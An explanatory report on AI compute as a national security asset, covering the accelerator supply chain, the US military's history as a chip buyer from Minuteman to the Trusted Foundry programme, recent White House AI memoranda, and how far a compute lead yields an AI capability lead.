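# AI computing power as a national security asset, and how defence officials deal with private chip makers

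## What is AI compute, and who controls its supply?

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or electrical power. Nearly all compute for advanced AI comes from AI accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. A small number of private companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate the supply of these chips. Governments now treat access to them as a national security matter. Defence and intelligence agencies want accelerators for their own AI systems, and the United States restricts their sale to China.

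The suppliers sell mostly to other companies, so US officials have to deal with them as outsiders, by consulting them, buying from them, paying for some of their factories and blocking some of their exports. The term "chip maker" covers several kinds of business. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no factories. TSMC, of Taiwan, runs foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Intel both designs and manufactures chips.

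### What an accelerator does

An ordinary computer processor works quickly through varied instructions, a few at a time, whereas AI models need the same simple arithmetic repeated many times. A neural network, the technology behind most current AI, is a huge set of numbers called weights, and using it consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers and adding up the results. Most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so thousands of small arithmetic units can do them at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) already had that layout, because colouring millions of pixels on a screen also takes many similar calculations at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training AI.

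Chips differ in speed, so a raw count of them is not very informative. The research group Epoch AI converts them into "H100 equivalents". According to its *AI Chip Sales*, it divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure. The measure relies on paper specifications, and real performance varies with the task, but no better common unit is in wide use. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, and those chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

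Accelerators are used for both training and inference. In training, they repeatedly run example data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference. In inference, they run the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to answer a user's question. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can take tens of thousands of connected accelerators, while a single copy of the finished model runs on a tiny fraction of that number.

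Inference still takes a lot of compute in total, because so many people use the models. Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference across all users takes many times as much compute as training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports a more even split for OpenAI, which used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half to serve roughly a billion users. The two claims are compatible, since most of a laboratory's research compute goes to experiments, not the final training run. A defence agency that wants to run a commercial model on its own secure network needs far fewer chips than the company that trained it.

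### From design to data centre

AI accelerators begin as designs, and the largest designer by computing power shipped is Nvidia, a company based in California. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses H100 equivalents, gives Nvidia 65.5% of the AI computing power that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei, the only Chinese company in the group, about 3%. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90%, but of data centre GPUs only, which leaves out the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

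A foundry needs lithography machines to make chips from the design. These machines project the circuit pattern onto a coated silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Dutch company ASML made all the world's EUV machines, using technology that had taken several decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also report a dissenting view that a manufacturer could make high-end chips without EUV, but significantly less efficiently.

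TSMC buys those machines and manufactures the chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 5.9% and SMIC of China at 5.4%. These shares are only a rough guide to AI because the market also includes chips for phones, televisions and much else. For the more advanced processes alone, Sastry and colleagues cite a TSMC share of about 90% in 2020. But Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to reach 44% this year under a much wider definition of the market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs.

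TrendForce found that TSMC's production lines for the two generations of chip that AI servers mostly use were fully booked in the second quarter. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. But those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and neither company has yet taken most AI accelerator work from TSMC. Most of the world's advanced AI chips therefore still depend on a Taiwanese company, which strongly influences Taiwan's own security policy.

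A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, so AI accelerators sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which three companies supply. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein used Korean regional export statistics rather than company accounts, so its estimate is rough. Either way, the two South Korean companies hold about four-fifths of the market.

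Advanced packaging is the separate manufacturing step that joins processor and memory. TSMC also leads in this step, with a process called CoWoS that mounts both on a shared base with very dense wiring. Zeng reports that TSMC raised its monthly CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers and that some orders were spilling over to other firms.

Nvidia secures its place in these queues by committing to purchases far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing to US regulators. Memory alone accounted for $160 billion of its commitments in August, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. In ordinary commerce, a buyer who places a smaller order later has to wait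 behind Nvidia.

Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta and American firms such as Dell and Supermicro then assemble the finished accelerators into servers and racks. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs in one cabinet so that they work almost as a single machine. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists racks already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. She adds that power, cooling and networking now limit what operators get out of such a system about as much as the chips do. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically draws around twice the power of the accelerators inside it.

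Few companies can pay for such buildings. The biggest operators are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Hyperscalers use some of their chips for their own models and products and rent out others as cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier models, own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main cloud providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. An official who wants to know who is training what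 would therefore need information from the cloud companies as well as Nvidia's sales records.

### Why governments can govern chips

Governments were already subsidising chip factories and restricting chip exports by February 2024, when Sastry and eighteen colleagues, several of them then at OpenAI, published a paper that gave these policies a theoretical basis. They credited the researcher Tim Hwang with an earlier statement of the idea in 2018, but later discussion mostly starts from their version. They argued that four properties make compute much easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people).

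AI compute is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, usually in one place.

AI compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at once. A published algorithm has no such limits, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

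An inspector can measure AI compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but there is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

The supply chain for AI compute is concentrated. A rule that binds ASML, TSMC or Nvidia affects most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a newcomer would need many years to replace any of these companies.

They concluded from this that governments should monitor the development of AI as well as its use. Once a model has been trained, thieves can copy its weights and run them undetected on modest hardware. The large cluster used to train the model is far easier to detect.

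The paper acknowledges a gap in this argument that matters particularly for defence. A small, specialised military system may need little compute and still be dangerous, so controls on large clusters would miss it. Concentration gives a government few companies to regulate, but it also gives those companies bargaining power, since an official who falls out with TSMC has no other supplier to turn to. No single government has authority over the whole chain. Washington can give orders to Nvidia, but for ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix it needs either their governments' cooperation or some legal hold on the American technology they use.

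### The government as a customer

Five parts of the US government handle most of its dealings with chip makers. The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys computing for the armed forces. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on chips, which require companies to get a government licence before sending specified goods or technology abroad. The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, whose supercomputers simulate nuclear weapons, among other things. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The White House sets policy for the other four through presidential orders and memoranda.

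The Defense Department is by far the largest federal buyer of AI, though it is small compared with the cloud companies. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts 1,319 AI contracts at the department, compared with 134 at the Department of Health and Human Services, which came second.

Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. According to secwatch.observer's summary, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from all other data centre customers. Nvidia publishes no figure for the US government. Its finance chief, quoted by Tunguz, mentioned "sovereign customers", which covers governments around the world, as one source of growth in the second group. That group also includes AI start-ups and ordinary businesses.

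One has to judge the government's share from individual purchases. One of the largest in recent years is a classified request for about $9 billion, which the White House approved in May 2026 so that intelligence agencies could run frontier models on their own networks. According to Hoodline's *D.C. Power Play* (2026), a second-hand account, the money would go to Nvidia systems and the data centres to house them, and Congress still had to approve it. At the October rate, Nvidia's data centre business takes in $9 billion about every eight days. S&P Global (2026) put hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia at $48.7 billion in the previous quarter, so they grew by $11.4 billion in three months, more than the entire request. OpenAI alone has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

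Some government demand for chips isn't recorded as government demand, because agencies rent from the same cloud providers as everyone else. ExecutiveBiz reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plans to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs on secure infrastructure for federal and national security work. Nvidia would presumably book those as sales to a large cloud provider. But in the same expansion, AWS is to add 2 million GPUs across its worldwide network in 2027 and 2028, 20 times as many as in the government project.

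The military was once the chip industry's leading customer, but the public sector's share of AI computing fell only recently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities worldwide owned about 60% of AI supercomputer capacity in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The true shift may be larger, because companies are less likely to publish details of their machines. Agencies can rent time on many of these private systems, so their access has fallen less than their ownership, but companies now set the terms for much of that access.

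## How did the US military go from leading chip buyer to minor customer?

The US government was almost the only customer for the first integrated circuits. An integrated circuit combines many transistors, or tiny electrical switches, on a single piece of silicon, and every chip in today's data centres is one. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first in 1958 without government money. Slomovic (1988) adds in *Anteing Up*, a RAND history of the industry, that Texas Instruments knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. Each service was then funding its own approach to miniaturisation, and the Army spent $26 million on one of them. None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit, and the government mattered far more as a buyer than as a funder of its development.

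### Minuteman and Apollo

Private companies at first doubted the new chips, known as integrated circuits. IBM, the biggest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both systems needed light, reliable electronics, and electronics with thousands of separate components often failed at the connections between them. Texas Instruments won the contract to produce 13 custom circuits for the missile, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*.

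The figures below come from Slomovic's data on US integrated circuit shipments, with other buyers' purchases calculated by subtraction. The figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates. "Government" includes NASA, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission as well as the Defense Department.

| Year | Government purchases ($ million) | All other purchases ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
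| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government bought more every year, and its share fell only because commercial sales grew much faster. Its early orders helped start that growth. Chip manufacturers waste less as they gain experience, so large orders brought costs down. The government also paid high prices for the first units, made payments while work was still under way, and wanted a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between companies. Robert Noyce of Fairchild, the other pioneer of the integrated circuit, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of initial government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development.

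Cheap chips then went into computers, calculators, watches and cars. Military and aerospace customers accounted for half of US semiconductor sales in 1960, 10% in 1979 and about 7% by the mid-1980s. They were also harder to serve, because their chips had to survive extremes of temperature and radiation and pass elaborate reliability tests. The supplier had to keep making the same part for as long as the weapon stayed in service, and order sizes were hard to predict. A company with a growing commercial business had less and less reason to accept these conditions.

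### The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme

By the late 1970s new chip technology was reaching weapons ten or more years after it reached commercial products, and the delay was growing, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). In response, the Pentagon began paying for advanced military chips directly in March 1980, through its Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme. Six contractors developed chips with features 1.25 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and three of them went on to 0.5 microns. The cost rose from an initial estimate of about $200 million to a final figure of about $918 million. Congress's audit office, GAO (1985), attributed cost increases to the programme's widening scope and also found significant delays.

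The contractors did produce 38 types of working chips. The programme also created VHDL, a language for describing a circuit precisely enough to simulate it before manufacture. Commercial engineers adopted VHDL as a standard and still use it.

The chips were slow to reach weapons. Slomovic found that only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving them in 1988, because they were expensive and the managers of weapons programmes didn't want to risk untried parts. Leonard Weisberg, the VHSIC programme's original architect, was more positive two years later in a signed article in the VHSIC Program Office's final report. He counted more than 40 programmes that had designed VHSIC technology into future products or were doing so, and estimated that military designers got advanced chips three to five years sooner than they otherwise would have. But Weisberg was by then a vice president at Honeywell,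 one of the main contractors, so his assessment is hardly neutral. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, finds no major technical advances and credits the programme mainly with pushing US chip makers towards long-term research.

The programme also caused conflict between the Pentagon and its contractors. Officials restricted commercial use of the technology for fear that the Soviet Union would copy it. The contractors had invested about $300 million of their own money, by Slomovic's count, and wanted to sell to the much larger civilian market. They also wanted to keep the results from their rivals, while the Pentagon wanted to share them among defence suppliers. Some companies stayed out. Intel refused from the beginning, and by 1988 it was about to release the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

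The Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices reported in *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992) that VHSIC had absorbed nearly all of the department's money for silicon research in the 1980s. The group concluded that special defence chips could not match commercial ones for quality, reliability, performance and cost together, and it advised the Pentagon to buy all but a small fraction of its chips from commercial production lines. The department was then buying about $3 billion of semiconductors a year from a US industry that produced more than $30 billion. Many of those chips came inside ordinary equipment such as workstations and telephone switches.

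### SEMATECH and the disputed recovery

Meanwhile, the commercial industry that the Pentagon increasingly relied on was losing ground to Japan. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, another advisory panel, warned that this could become a national security problem. That year, fourteen US companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's planned budget of $200 million a year (Flamm and Wang, 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*). The money came through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put total federal funding at about $850 million.

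SEMATECH tested chip-making equipment, set common standards for it and, increasingly, paid American suppliers to improve it, but it did not design or sell chips. Its largest project, at $145 million up to 1992, was to help two US companies catch up in lithography, where Japanese firms held more than 80% of the world market. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) found the consortium on schedule to make chips with 0.35-micron features using only American equipment by the end of that year. SEMATECH and several members told GAO that this would bring US equipment level with Japan's but not ahead of it.

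US chip makers stopped losing market share at about this time. Their share of world sales rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991, and they grew stronger during the 1990s. Many people in the industry give SEMATECH some of the credit, but GAO wrote that the size of its contribution was "not clear". Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* lists other explanations: the dollar had fallen, the US had made trade deals with Japan, and memory chips, in which Japanese firms were strongest, had become less important.

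Factory yields, the percentage of working chips on each wafer, are some of the better evidence that SEMATECH worked. The consultancy VLSI Research credited the consortium with cutting Japan's lead in yields from 15 percentage points in 1986 to 9 in 1991. But the yearly figures GAO printed fit that claim poorly. Japan's lead peaked at 19 points in 1987 and had already fallen to 11 by 1989, and Flamm and Wang describe 1988 and 1989 as a slow start for SEMATECH. American factories were evidently improving before the consortium could have helped them much.

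Economists have mostly argued about the narrower question of whether the subsidy was justified. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) considered two possible effects of SEMATECH. If it committed members to research that also benefits their rivals, which companies tend to neglect, members should spend more on research and a subsidy makes sense. If it saved members from duplicating each other's research, they should spend less, and they would have good reason to cooperate at their own expense. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members in a sample of 71 companies and estimated that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which they took as support for the second possibility. Their sample included only six of the fourteen members, and they did not try to test whether SEMATECH caused the industry's recovery, a task they called exceedingly difficult.

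Flamm and Wang reworked the analysis with more companies and later years. They found errors in the original and could not get a stable estimate, though they still found weak signs of a modest fall in spending. They also argued that lower spending would not show the subsidy was unjustified, because in standard economic models companies that coordinate their research may spend less even when rivals gain some of the benefits. They gave more weight to the members' decision to keep SEMATECH going after federal funding ended in 1996, with larger contributions than before. This is good evidence that members found it useful, but it doesn't show that SEMATECH rescued the industry or whether the companies would have paid the whole cost from the start.

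The benefit to the Pentagon was always indirect. DARPA told GAO that it invested mainly to strengthen American chip manufacturing in general, and that transferring technology to the military's own facilities was secondary. Some of the general benefit also left the United States in 2001, when the Dutch company ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, one of the two lithography companies that SEMATECH had supported.

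### Supercomputers for the nuclear laboratories

The nuclear weapons laboratories kept more influence over the computers they bought, although they too came to depend on commercial chips. After the last US nuclear test in 1992, the Energy Department needed detailed simulations to check that ageing warheads would still work, so in the mid-1990s it began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative to buy computers that could run them. The first, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, cost about $50 million. It used more than 9,000 Intel Pentium Pro processors, which Intel also sold for office computers, and was the first machine to sustain a trillion calculations per second.

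Later purchases followed the same pattern. Roadrunner, which Los Alamos National Laboratory began running in 2008, used a version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory chose Nvidia GPUs for Sierra in 2018 and AMD accelerators for El Capitan, a $600 million system that became the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in November 2024.

In 2017 the Energy Department also awarded $258 million over three years to six companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia, for work on the next generation of supercomputers. A laboratory that buys early and has hard technical problems can therefore influence a chip's design, but it cannot provide much of the demand. Nvidia's data centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to October 2026, enough to pay for about 180 systems like El Capitan.

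### How a trusted foundry works

Buying commercial chips is a security risk when the buyer is a spy agency or the chip guides a missile, because someone at the factory could copy a secret design or add a hidden circuit that makes the chip fail or leak data. The NSA had its own small chip plant from 1990, run by National Semiconductor, but by the early 2000s the agency and the Pentagon also wanted access to more advanced commercial manufacturing inside the United States. In 2004 they set up the Trusted Foundry programme and signed a ten-year contract with IBM. IBM was the only US-based company that could meet the need, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), a GAO director's testimony to Congress.

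A trusted foundry is a commercial chip factory with extra security. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, checks the people and processes and accredits the supplier. The company must obtain security clearances for the facility and staff, and it controls who can see or alter a design. The Potomac Institute, a research organisation near Washington, describes the aims as integrity (the chip contains only what its designer intended), confidentiality and guaranteed access. To guarantee access, an NSA office held a single contract with IBM on behalf of the whole government, so an agency with a small order did not have to negotiate its own place in the factory's schedule.

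The programme later accredited other manufacturers, as well as companies that design, package and test chips. By August 2014 it had 64 trusted suppliers. Accreditation let them bid for government work but did not guarantee any. Only IBM offered leading-edge manufacturing, and Mak noted that the Pentagon's strategy dealt with tampering and leaks but not the risk of depending on one company.

### Why the trusted foundry fell behind

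Slomovic put the cost of a first-rate memory chip factory in 1988 at about $200 million. By 2015 a leading-edge factory cost several billion dollars to build, and Mak reported that running it could cost several billion more each year. An owner can recover those costs only by making huge numbers of chips and moving quickly to the next generation. The military needs small numbers of many different chips, sometimes for decades.

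One way to make small orders cheaper is to combine several customers' designs on one wafer so that they share the cost. A DARPA service called MOSIS began doing this in 1981. Sharing wafers helps a laboratory that wants a few prototypes, but it doesn't pay for a new factory.

IBM could not justify the expense either. In October 2014 it announced that it would hand its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was the government of Abu Dhabi, and paid the company $1.5 billion to take them. The US committee that reviews foreign investments on security grounds approved the sale, and the transfer went through in July 2015. In October 2015, Mak told Congress that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative to the plants. The Pentagon's contract moved to GlobalFoundries, with an option to renew each year until 2023.

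By 2017, the government's trusted chip-making technology was already ageing. Manufacturers name each generation of chip by a size in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the government was relying on a single trusted plant that could go no finer than 32 nanometres. TSMC was making phone processors at 10 nanometres that year. The Pentagon was also funding techniques that would let it use any foundry safely, which it hoped to have by 2019.

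In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometre process and stopped pursuing anything below 12, while TSMC, Samsung and Intel carried on. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* points out that Intel and TSMC had made chips for military and aerospace customers for years and considered their factories secure, but neither belonged to the Trusted Foundry programme. The Pentagon could buy from them, but they lacked the accreditation that its rules for sensitive custom chips relied on.

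GlobalFoundries still does trusted work at plants in New York and Vermont. Its current ten-year contract, from 2023, is worth $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. It covers chips at 12 nanometres and larger, which suit many radars, radios and missiles but not modern AI accelerators. Even Nvidia's H100, from 2022, needs a 5-nanometre-class process that TSMC runs. The National Academies concluded in 2024 that neither the Pentagon nor its contractors could maintain a leading-edge plant of their own, and that leading chip companies did not seek military business and sometimes avoided it.

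The Pentagon has since tried to regain secure access to newer processes by paying Intel $3 billion under a programme called Secure Enclave. Blessing reports that since February 2024 officials have needed approval from the head of their part of the department to buy certain chips from a non-trusted supplier. A 2025 instruction requires evidence that a chip is safe, partly because there is often no trusted supplier for it.

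## Why do governments treat compute as a strategic asset, and are they right?

The Pentagon set up trusted foundries to protect particular chips in particular weapons. Since 2024 US officials have made the much broader claim that the country's whole supply of AI compute is part of its military strength. They give four reasons. More compute yields more capable models. Armed forces that rely on AI will need enough capacity to run it in a crisis. A government that controls the supply of chips can deny them to rivals. And the supply could fail, because so much of it comes from Taiwan. Officials often present these reasons as a single argument, but each depends on different evidence, and some are stronger than others.

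### Three White House documents

President Biden set out the case in October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, usually called NSM-25. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it with NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union. CSIS calls the analogy imperfect because Biden was not asking for a similar build-up.

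Biden argued in the memorandum that because AI development "depends heavily on computational resources", the United States had to keep developing the best AI chips and building the most advanced data centres to stay ahead. He gave the intelligence agencies 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt them. The memorandum also lists better algorithms, industry investment and larger sets of training data as drivers of AI progress. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, likewise listed abundant compute among American strengths, alongside skilled people and private capital, and warned against taking any of them for granted.

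The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, argues that advanced compute makes new military capabilities possible, so keeping it from adversaries is a matter of national security. It also calls for bringing chip manufacturing back to the US and for agreements with cloud companies to give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), Biden's approach relied heavily on limiting chip exports, whereas Trump's officials actively promote American AI technology abroad. The plan combines both policies by supporting sales to friendly countries and denying compute to hostile ones.

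On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Its stated purpose largely concerns dependence. Trump wanted AI tools that would be available "when they matter most" and a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", and he ordered a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing. Two former officials assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who once led AI adoption at the NSA, sees it as an attempt to manage security agencies' awkward dependence on AI infrastructure they do not own. Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change from Biden's policy. He is surely right about compute, since both presidents started from the belief that the country with more of it will be stronger.

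### Does more compute make models more capable?

For more than a decade, developers have improved AI models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, both of which take more computation. But they have also found better algorithms, which are ways to design or train a model that get the same result with less computation. If algorithms improve fast enough, counting chips is a poor way to predict who will have the best model.

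Algorithms do improve very fast. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was increasing about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs six million chip-hours this year needs one million next year. Epoch AI's September 2026 study *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This figure isn't directly comparable with the first, because it covers the cost of using a model and also reflects cheaper chips and price competition. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold fall was far faster than the average.

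AI developers have begun to say the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders typically estimated, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that compute is a less accurate guide to the pace of progress than people outside the company expect, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

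This claim calls for some caution, because it makes Anthropic look good by saying that it trains more efficiently than its rivals. It also covers only "most" models, so the biggest ones may have used more compute, as a commenter points out in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). However, McCandlish used the figures to argue for a lower regulatory threshold, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so his argument was not obviously self-serving.

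METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI itself. The doubling is uncertain, since different analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

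Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, however, and most ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling compute while labour stays the same makes progress about 37% faster. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI will also buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Once he allows for that, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. The exponents are guesswork, but it is hard to dispute that progress depends on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips.

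Anthropic's spending supports him. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic would not spend this much if it thought compute had stopped mattering. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The first argument therefore holds in a weaker form. More compute lets a country's laboratories try more ideas, which should put them ahead over time, though it does not guarantee that their next training run will produce the best model.

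The size of the American lead is uncertain. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks the 3.5-fold advantage might make research about 1.9 times as fast. Tadepalli's formula gives about 1.8 times if both laboratories have the same amount of research labour. In both estimates, the advantage in research speed is much smaller than the advantage in compute.

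### How long does a tenfold lead last?

Suppose that one country has ten times as much compute as its rival and that both start with the same algorithms. The rival's algorithms then become six times as efficient every year, while the leader's do not improve at all. After t years the rival's compute does 6^t times as much useful work as before, so it draws level when 6^t = 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

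If both countries improve sixfold a year, the ratio stays at ten and the rival never catches up. If the leader improves more slowly than the rival, the number of years to parity is ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of the rival's rate over the leader's. With sixfold gains for the rival and fourfold gains for the leader, that is about 5.7 years.

The 1.3 years is how long a rival would need to reach a fixed target, not how long the leading country would keep its lead, because the leader would keep improving too. If the leader trains a model today that can break into well-defended networks, a rival with a tenth of the compute could train an equally good one in about 15 months, though the leader would by then have something better. The value of a compute advantage therefore depends on whether an official is worried about losing the lead or about a rival gaining a particular dangerous capability.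 The advantage can keep a country ahead for as long as it lasts, but it delays any one capability by only a year or two.

Real rivals seem to catch up faster than this. With Parrack's 3.5-fold gap between laboratories, the same formula gives a lag of about eight months, yet he describes the American lead in research as only a few months. This is probably partly because Chinese developers don't have to discover everything themselves. They can read published research and train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Parrack warns that the American lead is close to illusory if a rival can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing their weights.

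Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale, so a rival with less compute may gain less from the same idea. If its yearly gain were threefold, the rival in the one-sided example would take 2.1 years to reach parity. But in Davidson's illustration, which uses made-up numbers, an improvement grows from 1.1-fold to fourfold when the training run is 100,000 times larger. Across a tenfold gap, the effect would presumably be much smaller.

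### Would armed forces have enough capacity in a crisis?

The second argument is that a country at war would need more computing power for inference, even if every country had equally good models. Intelligence agencies would have far more intercepted messages and satellite images to sort through, and network defenders would face more attacks. Because chip factories are booked so far ahead, the armed forces would have to spend the first months relying on chips that were already installed.

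Extra computing capacity may now produce better answers as well as more of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a recent speed-up in progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This new method takes more compute per question. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) adds that some models keep improving when a user gives them more compute for a single task than they ever used for one task in training. Two armies with identical models could therefore get different results if one had many more chips.

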